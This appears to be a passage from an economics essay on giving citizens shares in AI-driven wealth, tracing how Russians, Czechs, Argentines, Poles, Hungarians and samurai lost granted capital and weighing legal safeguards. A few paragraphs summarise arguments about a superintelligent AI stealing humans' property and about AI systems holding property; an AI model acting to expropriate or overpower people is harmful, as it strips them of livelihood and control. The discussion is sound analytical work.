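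An incentive of that size would almost certainly raise turnout. Australia fines people only A$20 for failing to vote in a federal election, and about nine in ten registered voters vote. Higher turnout would be a gain, since the Israeli experiment found no effect on turnout and the Finnish study found at most a small one. But the accounts would hold a "synthetic security", a claim that follows share prices, so their owners would probably get no votes in the companies. The plan does not specify who would vote the fund's third.

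Giving shares only to voters would also exclude many of the people whom universal basic capital is supposed to help. About a third of adult citizens did not vote in 2024, and non-voters are on average younger and poorer than voters. Federal law makes it a crime to pay people for voting, so Congress would probably have to write an exception. More worryingly, anyone whom officials removed from the electoral roll could lose a year's shares as well as a vote. States already disagree about whether people with criminal convictions may vote and how often to remove inactive voters from the rolls. Politicians could use such rules to take both political influence and future capital away from a group of opponents.

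## How have populations lost capital they had been given?

Governments have several times given a whole population or class capital, or an income that worked like capital, and most recipients lost much of it. They usually sold it cheaply, left it with managers who stripped it of value, or had to exchange it for a promise from the state. Open confiscation was rare.

### Russia's vouchers

When communist rule ended, the Russian state owned nearly all of the country's industry. Some reformers wanted to give it to the whole population because Russians had helped create that wealth over decades, as Supyan recounts in the journal *Demokratizatsiya*. Sanders and Yelizarova now make much the same argument for public shares in AI.

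From October 1992 the government offered a voucher to each of Russia's 148 million citizens, according to The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*. It had a face value of 10,000 roubles and cost 25, or about five American cents. The owner could bid with it at auctions of company shares, hand it to an investment fund or sell it. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Privatizing Russia*, report that people had collected almost 97 percent of the vouchers by the end of January 1993. (The three economists advised the programme.)

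But the managers and workers of each company could buy first. In 77.8 percent of companies, they chose terms that let them buy 51 percent of the shares, all of them voting, at 1.7 times their July 1992 book value. Inflation was around 20 percent a month, so this price was soon very low in real terms. On average, only about 21 percent of a company's shares went to the voucher auctions, where managers could bid again.

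Boycko and colleagues acknowledge that insiders did so well because they could have blocked the whole programme. Managers and workers controlled the factories in practice and had strong lobbies in parliament. They got the majority of the shares, while everyone else, who had no power to block the programme, got a chance to bid for about a fifth.

Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, had predicted that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars. Up to June 1993, it sold for less than $10. The auction prices implied that all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion, and that ZIL, a truck maker with more than 100,000 workers, was worth about $16 million. An equal share of the whole for every citizen would have been worth $34 to $68, and a fifth of that is $7 to $14. People who sold a voucher for $10 therefore got roughly what the auctions implied it was worth.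 The price was probably so low because buyers doubted that a company run by its old managers would ever pay outside shareholders anything.

Pooling the vouchers in funds did not help much. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds*, about 500 active funds collected 23.2 percent of all vouchers but got only 5.7 percent of the ownership of the privatised companies. They had to buy at the open auctions, where shares cost far more than insiders had paid.

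*The Voucher Is Merely a Beginning*, in The Moscow Times, pointed out that after 20 months Russia had more shareholders than the United States. But the most valuable companies went to far fewer people. In 1995 the government borrowed from a handful of bankers against large stakes in oil and metals companies and did not repay the loans. The bankers then ran the auctions of those stakes and won most of them. One group got 78 percent of the oil company Yukos for about $309 million, and by 2003 Yukos had a stock market value of more than $30 billion.

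People who kept their shares could still lose through dilution. In 1999 Yukos got shareholder meetings at three of its oil-producing subsidiaries to approve issuing new shares to little-known offshore companies. These would have more than doubled the number of shares in each subsidiary. The largest outside investor, the American Kenneth Dart, fought the plan, and Yukos later bought him out. Few Russians with a handful of shares could have afforded the same fight.

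The vouchers met little public resistance while people could still have changed the terms. More than 60 percent of Russians supported privatisation in 1993, and Boycko and colleagues suggest that it helped President Boris Yeltsin win a referendum that April. By the time many voters had turned against privatisation, the new owners had money and television stations, which they used to help Yeltsin beat a Communist challenger in 1996.

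### Czechoslovakia's investment funds

Czechoslovakia offered its citizens a better deal, because most of the shares in the scheme went to voucher holders rather than insiders. Every adult could buy a book of vouchers for about $35 and bid for shares in more than 1,600 businesses with a combined book value of $14 billion, according to McGraw Hill's *Voucher privatization in Czechoslovakia*.

By the end of 1991 fewer than a million people had signed up. According to *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*, registration rose because the Harvard Fund, which had no connection to the university, promised in mid-January 1992 to buy back its investors' shares for at least ten times what the vouchers had cost. Other funds copied the offer, and millions of people registered within weeks. About 8 million eventually took part.

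Few voucher holders knew how to value a factory, so they let investment funds choose shares for them. According to *Investment Privatization*, 264 registered funds received 72 percent of the voucher points in the first round. By 1996, about 15 funds owned two-thirds of the shares on the Prague stock exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996).

The citizens owned the funds, but separate companies managed them. *Voucher funds in transitional economies* explains that a management company typically belonged to whoever had set up the fund, such as a bank, and earned a fee fixed by contract. This gave the managers poor incentives. Suppose a fund owned 20 percent of a factory and its manager took 2 percent of the fund's value each year. If the manager's work raised the factory's value by 10 million crowns, the fund gained 2 million and the yearly fee rose by 40,000. If the manager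 instead got the factory to sell a warehouse worth 10 million to the manager's own firm for 1 million, the manager gained 9 million at once. Czechs called this tunnelling, a term now used in academic finance.

More than 800,000 people had given their vouchers to the Harvard funds. The funds' founder, Viktor Kožený, moved to the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Prague court sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison for fraud. Some funds were not fraudulent, and anyone who managed to sell for ten times the price of the vouchers made a good profit. But *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization*, a World Bank study of Russia and the Czech Republic, found that dividends had been extremely low and that the funds had either failed to increase the value of their holdings or withheld the gains from investors. Pistor and Spicer, in *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization and Beyond*, came to a similar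 conclusion about most funds in both countries.

Czech voters reacted in 1998, when the Social Democrats won an election after promising a "clean hands" campaign against corruption. Parliament also passed a law that forced the funds to let investors cash in their holdings, but by then many funds had little left to pay out.

This risk applies to any scheme that puts citizens' AI shares in a pooled fund, but less to the index funds in Trump Accounts. Those funds own small stakes in large listed companies, so a manager could not easily make one of the companies sell a warehouse cheaply. A fund with big stakes in private AI companies would need closer supervision.

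### Three governments take over pension accounts

Argentina, Hungary and Poland had required workers to save for retirement in individual accounts with private managers. Between 2008 and 2014 their governments took most of the money back and gave savers mainly a promise of a state pension in exchange.

Argentina took over its citizens' pension savings the fastest. Since 1994, workers who chose the private system had paid 11 percent of their wages into pension accounts. On October 21, 2008, during the global financial crisis, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that the state would take over nearly $30 billion in savings. The Buenos Aires stock market fell by nearly 11 percent (Barrionuevo, *Argentina Nationalizes $30 Billion in Private Pensions*, 2008). The Senate approved the law 30 days after the announcement, by 46 votes to 18 (MercoPress, *Government hails nationalization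 of pension funds*, 2008). It took effect on publication, and the government immediately redirected the workers' contributions to the state pension agency, according to a cable from the US Embassy in Buenos Aires (2008).

Argentina's Law 26.425 abolished individual pension accounts and moved their owners into a single public scheme in which current workers pay for current pensioners, as Mesa-Lago explains in *La ley de reforma de la previsión social argentina*. About 9.5 million people got a promise of a state pension in place of their savings, and they could not choose to keep their accounts.

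The companies that managed the accounts had better prospects of compensation than the savers. *Renationalization of a pension system facing a black hole*, in the socialist magazine International Viewpoint, reports a government estimate that the companies could claim $1.435 billion in new Treasury bills. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, lists a 2019 claim by the Dutch owners of one manager under an investment treaty between the Netherlands and Argentina, which Argentine savers could not use.

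The state also received shares that the pension funds had held in dozens of Argentine companies. At first a rule limited it to 5 percent of the votes in each company. In 2011 the government removed that limit and appointed more directors, so the savers' capital gave the president influence on the boards of private companies.

Argentines did protest, and LatinFinance (2008) pictured a pensioner banging pot lids outside Congress. But the accounts had just lost money in the crisis, many savers resented the managers' high fees, and more than half of the assets were already government debt. Kirchner said she was protecting retirees from the markets, while critics suspected she needed the money for debt payments due in 2009. Both may have been true. The takeover still has defenders. In a letter published by Global Issues (2021), economists and pension experts argued that a pension system exists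 to give old people an income and has no obligation to insurance companies.

Hungary let people keep their private pension savings but penalized those who did. In late 2010 the government diverted all pension contributions to the state and gave about 3 million members of private funds until the end of January 2011 to say whether they wanted to stay. Anyone who did nothing went back to the state scheme along with their savings. Those who stayed would lose the part of their state pension that future contributions would have earned, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The HHC turns to the European Court of Human Rights*. About 97 percent went back, and in summer 2011 many of them received in cash whatever their savings had earned above inflation. It was then hard for most of them to argue that the state had seized their money, because on paper they had agreed.

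A woman known as E.B., whose first employer had to enrol her in a private pension fund in 2008, stayed in the fund and took Hungary to the European Court of Human Rights. She objected to the state taking her new contributions, according to XpatLoop's *Hungary Wins Lawsuit Regarding Private Pension Funds* (2013). European Pensions' *Court rules in favour of Hungary in private pension case* reports that the court declared the case inadmissible and will reject similar petitions without further investigation.

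In May 2013, however, the same court found that Hungary had violated the property rights of dismissed civil servants with a tax of up to 98 percent on their severance payments, imposed in 2010, as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* reports. The officials had already earned a particular sum, whereas E.B. complained about where future contributions would go. A claim to an AI dividend that depends on a yearly decision would look more like E.B.'s.

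Shareholders can have trouble getting a court to hear their complaints. When shareholders of two Hungarian savings banks complained about a law that had put the banks under central control, the European Court of Human Rights held that the banks should have brought the case themselves.

On February 3, 2014, Poland required its private pension funds to transfer 51.5 percent of every member's account to the state's social insurance institution. The funds dated from 1999, and the government had already cut contributions to them from 7.3 to 2.3 percent of pay, according to Retirement Income Journal's *Poland's experiment with private pension funds nears end*. The Polish Ministry of Finance's *Information on the transfer of part of open pension funds’ assets* puts the face value of the transferred securities at 153 billion zloty, including 130 billion in government bonds. The government then cancelled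 the bonds, which reduced public debt by an amount equal to 8.5 percent of national output, according to Jakubowski's *Open pension funds market after the reform of 2014*.

The state credited members with the same amount in its books, and this credit grows with the economy. The government had a fair argument that this changed little, because it had been borrowing to pay pensions while workers' contributions went to the funds, and the funds had been lending much of that money back to it. But a government bond is a contract that its owner can sell, and defaulting on it alarms other lenders, whereas parliament can reduce a book entry by changing a pension formula. The reform also gradually moves what is left of each account to the state during the ten years before retirement.

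Future contributions now went to the state unless a worker objected in writing, and the law restricted advertising by the funds during the four months workers had to decide. About 2.5 million of roughly 16 million members chose to keep contributing to the funds. Contributions to PZU's large fund fell by 70.2 percent in 2015. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected to the advertising ban but upheld the transfer (IPE, *Polish pension reform 'largely legal', Constitutional Tribunal rules*). It treated the compulsory contributions as public money, although members had received statements showing a balance in their own names.

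In all three countries, savers had never been able to withdraw the money, and each got some kind of pension promise in return. These two facts probably did more to limit protest than any legal argument. A young worker would not feel the loss for decades, and might lose nothing if the state kept its promise.

A company's charter can also fail to protect shareholders. The charter of the Argentine oil company YPF required anyone who took control, including the state, to offer to buy out the other shareholders. Argentina nationalised 51 percent of the company in 2012 without making this offer. A New York court awarded minority shareholders $16.1 billion, but an appeals court overturned the award on March 27, 2026, after more than a decade of litigation (Efraim and Morante, 2026, *Argentina's Fiscal Relief*). MercoPress (2026) noted that the shareholders could still appeal further.

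### How the samurai lost their income

Japan's samurai are the closest historical match for people whose work a state no longer needs. They were a hereditary class of warriors and officials, about 5 percent of the population, who received yearly stipends set in rice. After a revolution in 1868, the new government created an army of conscripts from all classes. It no longer needed the samurai as soldiers, but their stipends still took more than 30 percent of its spending.

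The government ended samurai stipends in stages, according to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*. In December 1873 it offered samurai with smaller stipends six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds, to give up their stipends permanently. It extended the offer to all stipend holders in 1874. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and paid only in bonds, worth about 174 million yen in total.

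The terms were harshest for the rich. A samurai's new income was the number of years' stipend that the bond was worth, multiplied by the interest rate:

*new yearly income* = *old stipend* × *years* × *interest rate*

For the smallest stipends, the state gave capital worth up to 14 years' income at 7 percent interest, which yielded as much as 98 percent of the old income. For the largest, it gave five years' income at 5 percent, which yielded 25 percent. But earlier cuts had left many of the smaller stipends close to subsistence, so most families couldn't live on the interest, as Yamada (2021) points out in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*.

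Four major revolts broke out within a year. In the largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, more than 30,000 former samurai fought the government, and the conscript army defeated them. The rebels had military training and a long tradition of rule, but their revolts were badly coordinated and most samurai stayed at home. Yamada argues that the government had kept the most capable samurai on its side by giving them work. About 30 percent of former samurai got jobs in the new state, many others became teachers, and the government lent money to those who wanted to start businesses.

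The rebellion also helped to reduce the real value of the bonds. The government printed about 27 million yen to pay for the war, and Ericson's *Financial Stabilization in Meiji Japan* traces the inflation that began in 1878 to these notes. The price of rice doubled between 1877 and 1880, so a family receiving 49 yen a year in interest could buy only half as much rice as before, even if it had stayed loyal to the government. A stipend set in rice, as under the old system, would have kept its value.

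Within ten years the samurai had sold about two-thirds of their bonds, mostly at low prices. The timing was bad, because sharp deflation in the early 1880s made the fixed interest payments valuable again. The state never defaulted and had redeemed every bond by 1906 (Basco and Tang, 2023, *The Samurai Bond*), but much of the money went to people who had bought from the samurai.

Some samurai and nobles did better after putting bonds into the new national banks. The two groups still held 58.5 percent of those banks' capital in 1884, though much of that share belonged to former lords and other wealthy families, who had the means to wait.

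A few samurai wanted to give up their stipends. Abei Iwane, a former official, complained to his governor in 1874 that local officials were preventing him from giving up his. In a passage that Sakeda and Akita translate, he argued that anyone who lives on unearned income for a day deprives someone else of a day's labour. His argument had some merit, because farmers paid most of the taxes that funded the stipends. It would not apply if machines produced the income, because nobody would have to work to support the recipients.

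### Ways a stake can disappear

The table sorts these losses by how they happened. Alaska's dividend supplies the example of non-payment.

| Route | What happens to the stake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Owners sell cheaply and a few buyers collect the stakes | Russian vouchers; samurai bonds |
| Dilution | The company issues new shares to somebody else | Yukos subsidiaries, 1999 |
| Seizure | The state takes the asset and offers a promise | Argentine, Hungarian and Polish pension accounts |
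| Tax | The owner keeps the claim but the state takes most of the payment | Hungary's 98 percent tax on severance pay |
| Inflation | The payment stays the same while prices rise | Samurai bonds, 1878–81 |
| Non-payment | Whoever owes the money pays less, or nothing | Alaska's veto in 2016 |
| Looting by managers | The people running a fund move its assets to themselves | Czech investment funds |

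The abolition of Sweden's wage-earner funds comes closest to seizure.

Only the compulsory end of the samurai stipends led to armed revolt. Inflation cost many samurai more, but nobody rose up over it. Railtrack's shareholders also organised over a sudden, visible loss. People who lived on an AI dividend would need to notice a gradual loss while it was still small.

Several of the losses also happened in two steps, the first of which replaced an asset with one whose value was easier to reduce. The Japanese government replaced rice with yen, which inflation could then devalue, and Poland replaced bonds with book entries, which parliament can change. How easily somebody could later reduce the value of what people receive matters more than its value on the day of the exchange, though people tend to look at the latter.

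### Flats and farms that people kept

Many of the Russians who got almost nothing from their vouchers did very well from another giveaway. A law of July 1991 let tenants of state housing take ownership of their flats for free. Private individuals now own well over 80 percent of Russian homes, often the same flats that their parents received. Both giveaways took place in the same chaotic decade, so the difference probably lies in the asset. A family knew what its flat was worth and didn't need a manager to run it. Nobody could dilute the family's ownership, as a company can dilute its shareholders' by issuing new shares, and a family that sold had to find somewhere else to live.

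Japan's postwar land reform is the other good example. Between 1947 and 1950, under American occupation, the government bought about a third of the country's farmland from landlords and sold it cheaply to the tenants who worked it. The share of land farmed by tenants fell from about 46 percent to about 10 percent. Ownership stayed widespread for decades, partly because laws limited farm size and restricted sales to outsiders. The farmers also formed powerful cooperatives, and the governing party needed their members' votes. The landlords had to accept fixed prices, partly in bonds, and inflation soon destroyed most of the value of these payments, much as it had hurt the samurai.

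These cases give some support to the ban on selling basic capital that Growiec and colleagues recommend. But a ban would not have protected Czechs from their fund managers, and Polish savers lost capital even though they could not sell their accounts.

The owners in both countries also used their property themselves. Japan needed its farmers to grow rice on the land they had received, so they had leverage as workers as well as owners. A share in a data centre gives its owner nothing to live in or work on. Retirement accounts are a closer comparison, and Australia's have lasted since 1992, but their funding depends on wages.

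### People who could still earn a living

Most of the people in these cases lost their capital but could still work. Russians stayed in their jobs, though employers often paid them late. Argentines kept earning wages, and International Viewpoint estimates that the takeover gave the government about $4.1 billion a year in new contributions from those wages. Many samurai found new work that the growing state badly needed.

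This makes the cases doubtful guides to full automation, which could make people either more or less likely to keep their capital. People with no wages would have far more to lose, so they would watch their stake more closely and fight harder for it, but they would have fewer means of fighting. The samurai had weapons and experience of war, and they lost to an army that no longer depended on them. A government with automated police could probably put down a revolt more cheaply, though it could not buy off its ablest opponents with jobs if there were none to offer.

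Governments might also have less reason to take the capital. Argentina, Hungary and Poland were short of money or under pressure to reduce their debts, and Japan was trying to pay for a modern army. A state growing rich from AI would not need its citizens' shares to balance a budget. It might still want the votes attached to them, as Argentina's government did once it held the pension funds' shares.

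These examples also don't show how often such losses happen, but the pension accounts give a rough idea. According to the letter published by Global Issues, 30 countries had privatised their pension systems, and most were reversing course by 2021. The signatories opposed privatisation and welcomed the reversals, so they had no reason to understate the number. Still, the accounts lasted less than 20 years in many of these countries, even though they were compulsory and in workers' own names, and the countries still depended on those workers.

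## What would protect owners whose work is no longer needed?

Japan's rulers paid the samurai stipends while they needed their service, and ended the stipends after conscripts took over their work. People who make a promise to a strong group may break it once the group is weak, which economists call a commitment problem. Citizens might get their AI shares while employers and governments still depend on them, but they would have to live on those shares after that dependence ended.

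### Why promises to the powerless fail

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Our Argument*, use the commitment problem to explain why ruling elites gave poor people the vote. Suppose crowds fill the streets and could bring down the government. The elite can offer to tax the rich and give the money to the poor, but once the crowds go home, it will have no reason to keep paying. People who foresee this will want a say over future decisions as well as money, and the elite can give them one by extending the vote. J. R. Stephens, a campaigner in Britain's Chartist movement, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question" in 1839. Acemoglu and Robinson think he was right, because votes could secure workers' future dinners as well as that day's.

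A bank can believe a company's promise because a court will enforce it. Acemoglu points out in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that no outside body can force a country's rulers to keep their promises. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared that year, adds that this lack of enforcement can block even reforms that would benefit society as a whole.

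It also matters how often the threat comes back. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, model a country where the poor can revolt only in some years. Say the elite pays each poor person $1,000 in a year when revolt is possible and nothing otherwise. If the threat returns in nine years out of ten, people can expect an average of $900 a year and may settle for the money. If it returns in one year out of ten, they can expect only $100, so they hold out for the vote. This may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the late nineteenth century, got a welfare state so early. (Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected the paper's main formal result, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes, so the model is a better guide to the logic than to any exact threshold.)

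The historical evidence is reasonably good. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites Aidt and Jensen's finding that European countries between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when revolution looked more likely. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, elite rivalries and middle-class pressure also played a part, and that their theory explains men's suffrage better than women's.

Under full automation, people would permanently lose the ability to threaten to stop work, and perhaps the ability to threaten revolt. People in democracies would still have the vote, which Acemoglu and Robinson consider hard to take away once a country has granted it. Political parties and trade unions develop around the vote and would lose a lot without it, and the majority gains more control over the army. The vote could survive full automation, but it would be less well defended because unions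 would be weaker and there would be no soldiers who might refuse orders.

### When seizure would pay

A simple model shows what changes. People in power have a selfish reason to honour citizens' stakes as long as

*G* ≤ *L* + *R* + *T*

Here *G* is the yearly income that seizing the stakes would bring. *L* is the cost of lost cooperation, as angry workers strike, slow down or emigrate. *R* is the cost of dealing with resistance. *T* is the cost of damaged trust, as investors who fear they will be next put their money elsewhere.

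An imaginary country produces $1,000 billion a year, of which workers contribute $600 billion. Citizens' stakes pay them $100 billion. If seizing those stakes made workers produce a tenth less, it would cost $60 billion in lost output. Resistance would cost another $30 billion and damaged trust $20 billion. After full automation, the country produces $2,000 billion and the stakes pay $400 billion. Machines produce everything, so nobody has any work to withhold. Automated policing makes resistance cheaper to suppress, while the cost of damaged trust doubles with the economy, to $40 billion.

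| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from seizing the stakes (*G*) | 100 | 400 |
| Lost cooperation (*L*) | 60 | 0 |
| Resistance (*R*) | 30 | 10 |
| Damaged trust (*T*) | 20 | 40 |
| Total cost of seizing | 110 | 50 |

Seizure costs $10 billion more than it brings in before automation, but brings in $350 billion more than it costs afterwards. These figures are invented, but removing the cost of lost cooperation would be enough to make seizure profitable even if nothing else changed. The stakes also become a more tempting target as they grow, so a scheme that paid people well would need more protection than one that paid them $6 a year.

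The people in power might already be so rich that they value an extra dollar at very little. In this example, they would leave the stakes alone if they valued it at less than 12.5 cents. They might also be decent, or want to win an election. Or they might not know how much people would put up with, and so stay well short of the limit. *Crisis without Collapse* proposes adding this kind of uncertainty to models of revolt. All of these reasons are plausible, but all except the election depend on the rulers' character or caution rather than on anything citizens could do.

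*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) is more hopeful about a similar choice. In its model, a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people needs zinc that they own, which it can buy or steal. It buys if people can punish theft severely enough. If they cannot, they may be able to flee to a rival AI that takes less from them. If they are trapped, a patient AI will still take only part of what they produce, because people who lose everything produce less the next year. Even an AI with no long-term interest in them cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet, so it may have to pay in advance. In this model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish theft, cannot leave, and are facing a short-sighted AI.

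But all of these protections except punishment depend on people producing something. A farmer whose whole harvest is taken may not plant the next year, whereas a ruler who seizes a citizen's share in an automated data centre loses no output, because the machines run equally well for the new owner. Under full automation, Thompson's argument mostly depends on whether citizens can still punish a seizure.

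### Would owners defend each other?

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) set off a long argument about whether property would survive at all. Trammell and Patel predict that once machines can replace labour, the people who start rich and save the most will end up owning nearly everything, unless governments tax capital heavily. They think taxing capital would be easier than it is now, as long as democracy lasts, because high taxes could not discourage hard work if nobody needed to work, and because people resent inherited capital more than high wages.

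In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but asks why anyone would go on respecting property claims in such a world. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares asserting human property rights against a superintelligent AI to waving a crayoned index card at the sea. That objection concerns AI beyond human control, but Mowshowitz also argues that if some people stay in charge, those with no capital or leverage will live on charity from a government or a billionaire. The charity might be generous, since supporting everyone would cost little compared with the total wealth, but the donors could stop giving it.

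Trammell and Ho are more hopeful, because rich countries already support people whose work employers don't want. But pensioners can vote, and many have working relatives who would otherwise have to look after them. Children are a useful comparison because they have such relatives but can't vote. In 2021 the U.S. Congress raised payments to as much as $3,600 a year per child, then let the increase lapse after a year. The child poverty rate, on the measure that counts such benefits, rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022. Congress has never let pensioners' income fall like that.

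This is only one case, and parents can vote on their children's behalf. Still, it suggests that having a vote protects people's payments more than working does, which is encouraging for people who would lose their jobs but keep their votes. But taxpayers expect to need a pension themselves one day, while the owner of a robot company would have little reason to expect to live on a citizen's dividend.

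Large owners might also protect small ones out of self-interest. Trammell and Ho observe that when one rich person cheats on taxes, the others pay for the legal system that catches him, and that each keeps paying because the rest would punish a refusal. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Assadi makes a related case for giving AI systems property of their own. Assadi claims that they would then not steal from people, because theft would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to them, and because they might fear being the next victims. The same reasoning could apply to billionaires, who ought to worry about their own very large accounts if the government cancelled 300 million small ones.

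How much this protects citizens depends on whether the billionaire sees the two accounts as the same kind of property. In the example above, seizure would be unprofitable only if damaged trust cost $390 billion a year, nearly a fifth of the country's output. Losses could reach that level if investors panicked, but most would have no reason to panic if a law canceled "citizens' shares" by name and no others. Mowshowitz argues that groups in power have often taken a weaker group's property while continuing to respect their own. The nineteenth-century United States did this on a vast scale, taking land from Native nations while its courts enforced settlers' titles and foreign investors kept lending.

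Citizens would be safer holding the same class of shares as founders, pension funds and foreigners, because a government could not easily harm one group without harming the others. This is a reason not to create a special class of shares for citizens, even though such a class could carry a veto over dilution.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people who are no longer needed for production could keep some power through the ability to destroy. They argue that AI may give more people that ability, for instance by helping them make biological weapons. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now have to get at a gym. They want people to have enough destructive power to win a say but not enough to cripple the world. Jan Kulveit, in a reply posted under the essay, objects that biological weapons endanger people much more than they endanger a state that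 runs on machines. Kulveit adds that if the threat did work, a state would have good reason to want fewer people free. The second point is especially strong, because any government would use such a threat to justify watching everyone closely.

Small owners could also fall behind even if nobody steals their shares. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a blog post, compares citizens living on AI shares to Europe's landed aristocrats. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories, and newcomers owned the factories. Commenters replied that many heirs of the nobility are still rich, but the wealth of some families is little evidence that the class as a whole kept its power.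 An index fund could likewise miss the most valuable new capital, because it buys companies that are already large and listed. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and most small investors can't buy into those companies.

### Constitutional protection

Entrenchment protects a right from repeal by an ordinary majority. An amendment to the U.S. Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so if citizens' stakes were in the Constitution, 13 states could prevent their removal. Passing the amendment to add them would be just as hard. The amendment would also need judges willing to enforce it and officials willing to obey those judges.

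Such a guarantee failed in India. At independence in 1947, more than 500 princes ruled a large part of the subcontinent, and the new government needed them to join peacefully. It promised them yearly tax-free payments, which the 1950 constitution guaranteed. By 1970 the princes no longer had states to withhold, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi tried to end the payments by amending the constitution. The amendment failed by a fraction of a vote in the upper house. Gandhi's government then withdrew official recognition from the princes, but the Supreme Court ruled this illegal. After a landslide election victory, Gandhi got the amendment through in December 1971.

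So the constitution delayed the end of the princes' payments by about a year and meant that Gandhi had to fight an election first. The princes were rich and few, and many Indians thought the payments indefensible. A dividend that went to every voter would be much harder to abolish through an election, though perhaps no harder to abolish if elections stopped mattering.

Entrenchment also makes mistakes harder to correct. An amendment that gave everyone a right to shares in today's AI developers could leave people with worthless stock if the profits went to chipmakers. A general ban on taking property might protect the largest fortunes from the progressive capital tax that Trammell and Patel want. Mowshowitz calls such a tax the "nice" case of not respecting private property. A better amendment would guarantee each person a minimum share of national capital and leave everything above it open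 to taxation.

### What the takings clause covers

The U.S. Constitution already says that the government may not take private property for public use "without just compensation". A citizen who owned AI shares outright could sue under this clause if Congress confiscated them. It is a real protection, and the Sanders fund would lack it, because a government does not take private property when it spends its own fund. But it leaves several gaps:

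- A tax is generally not a taking. Congress could leave everyone's shares in place and tax away most of the dividends.
- A promised benefit may not count as property. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court let the government stop the pension of Ephram Nestor, whom it had deported for past membership of the Communist Party. Nestor had paid into Social Security for 19 years, but the court held that this gave him no accrued property right.
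- Shareholders may not be the right people to sue. When the government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80 percent of the company. AIG's former chief executive, Hank Greenberg, sued through a firm that had been its largest shareholder. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG.
- Compensation is only as good as the money. In 1933 the government made Americans hand in most of their gold for $20.67 an ounce, and the next year it raised the official price to $35.

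Courts also decide what counts as property. In 1955 the Supreme Court held that the Tee-Hit-Ton, a Tlingit group in Alaska, had no right to compensation for timber the government had sold from land they had long occupied. Congress had never recognised their ownership, so the court ruled that their claim to the land was not property protected by the takings clause.

The clause depends on judges being independent of the government and on the government obeying them. It also protects a billionaire's shares as much as a pensioner's, so it could raise the cost of buying out large owners to give everyone else a stake.

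### Individual title or a pooled fund

These cases, like Sweden's experience, support putting assets in people's own names. Someone with a personal account can show a court exactly what the government took. But Polish savers had personal statements and still lost, because the law treated their contributions as public money. Account owners have a much better case if the money was theirs to begin with and they can move it to another manager.

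A pooled fund does some things better than small owners, such as voting and checking on managers. A scheme could combine pooled management with individual ownership if an independent trustee invests the money and each citizen legally owns units in the fund. This would work only if the trustee, the courts and whoever keeps the register of owners all did their jobs. If the government could replace the trustee, it would control the votes even though citizens still owned their units.

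Personal accounts also make it easier to punish people one at a time. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze about 280 accounts linked to a protest by truck drivers in Ottawa. A federal court later ruled that the government's use of those powers was unjustified. Most of the protesters could go back to work, but a person who lived entirely on a citizen's account would have nothing else to live on while waiting for a court to rule.

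### Shares that nobody can sell

Growiec and colleagues want citizens to be unable to sell their basic capital, and Alaska has tested something similar for more than fifty years. In the late 1960s, oil companies needed a pipeline across land that Alaska Natives claimed. They could delay the pipeline because the federal government had stopped transferring such land until the claims were settled. In December 1971, the same month that India's princes lost their payments, Congress gave Alaska Natives about 44 million acres and $962.5 million in exchange for their other claims.

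The land and money went to new companies, including 12 regional corporations in Alaska and more than 200 village corporations. Each eligible person alive at the time usually got 100 voting shares in a regional corporation. They could leave the shares to their heirs but could not sell them for 20 years. As the deadline approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the companies and their land cheaply. In 1988 Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. No regional corporation has done so.

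The ban prevented what happened to Russia's vouchers, but it did not make the companies well run. The economist Steve Colt estimated that the regional corporations lost most of their original cash in business ventures over the first two decades. Some later became very successful. Shareholders of a badly run corporation could vote against its directors but could not sell their shares and invest elsewhere. Children born after the law passed got nothing unless they inherited shares or existing shareholders voted to issue new ones, which some corporations have done. A universal scheme would need to create a stake for each new child, which would slightly dilute everyone else's.

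The rule against selling shares depends on the company refusing to register sales and on courts refusing to enforce private deals that get round it. People short of money might promise their future dividends to a lender, so Trammell and Ho suggest restricting loans against future payments, as American law does with Social Security. Trammell and Patel go further and consider a legal limit on how fast people can spend their assets. They point out that if a family spent its capital after full automation, it could probably never earn it back.

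These limits protect people from poverty but take away some of their independence. They also don't stop a government from seizing the shares. If anything, a central register of shares that nobody can move makes seizure easier.

### Assets in several countries

A government can easily seize a data centre in its own territory, but not one abroad. If citizens owned shares in companies around the world, they would lose only part of their income if one country seized assets. Foreign owners can also sometimes use investment treaties that local citizens cannot, as the Dutch owners of the Argentine pension manager did.

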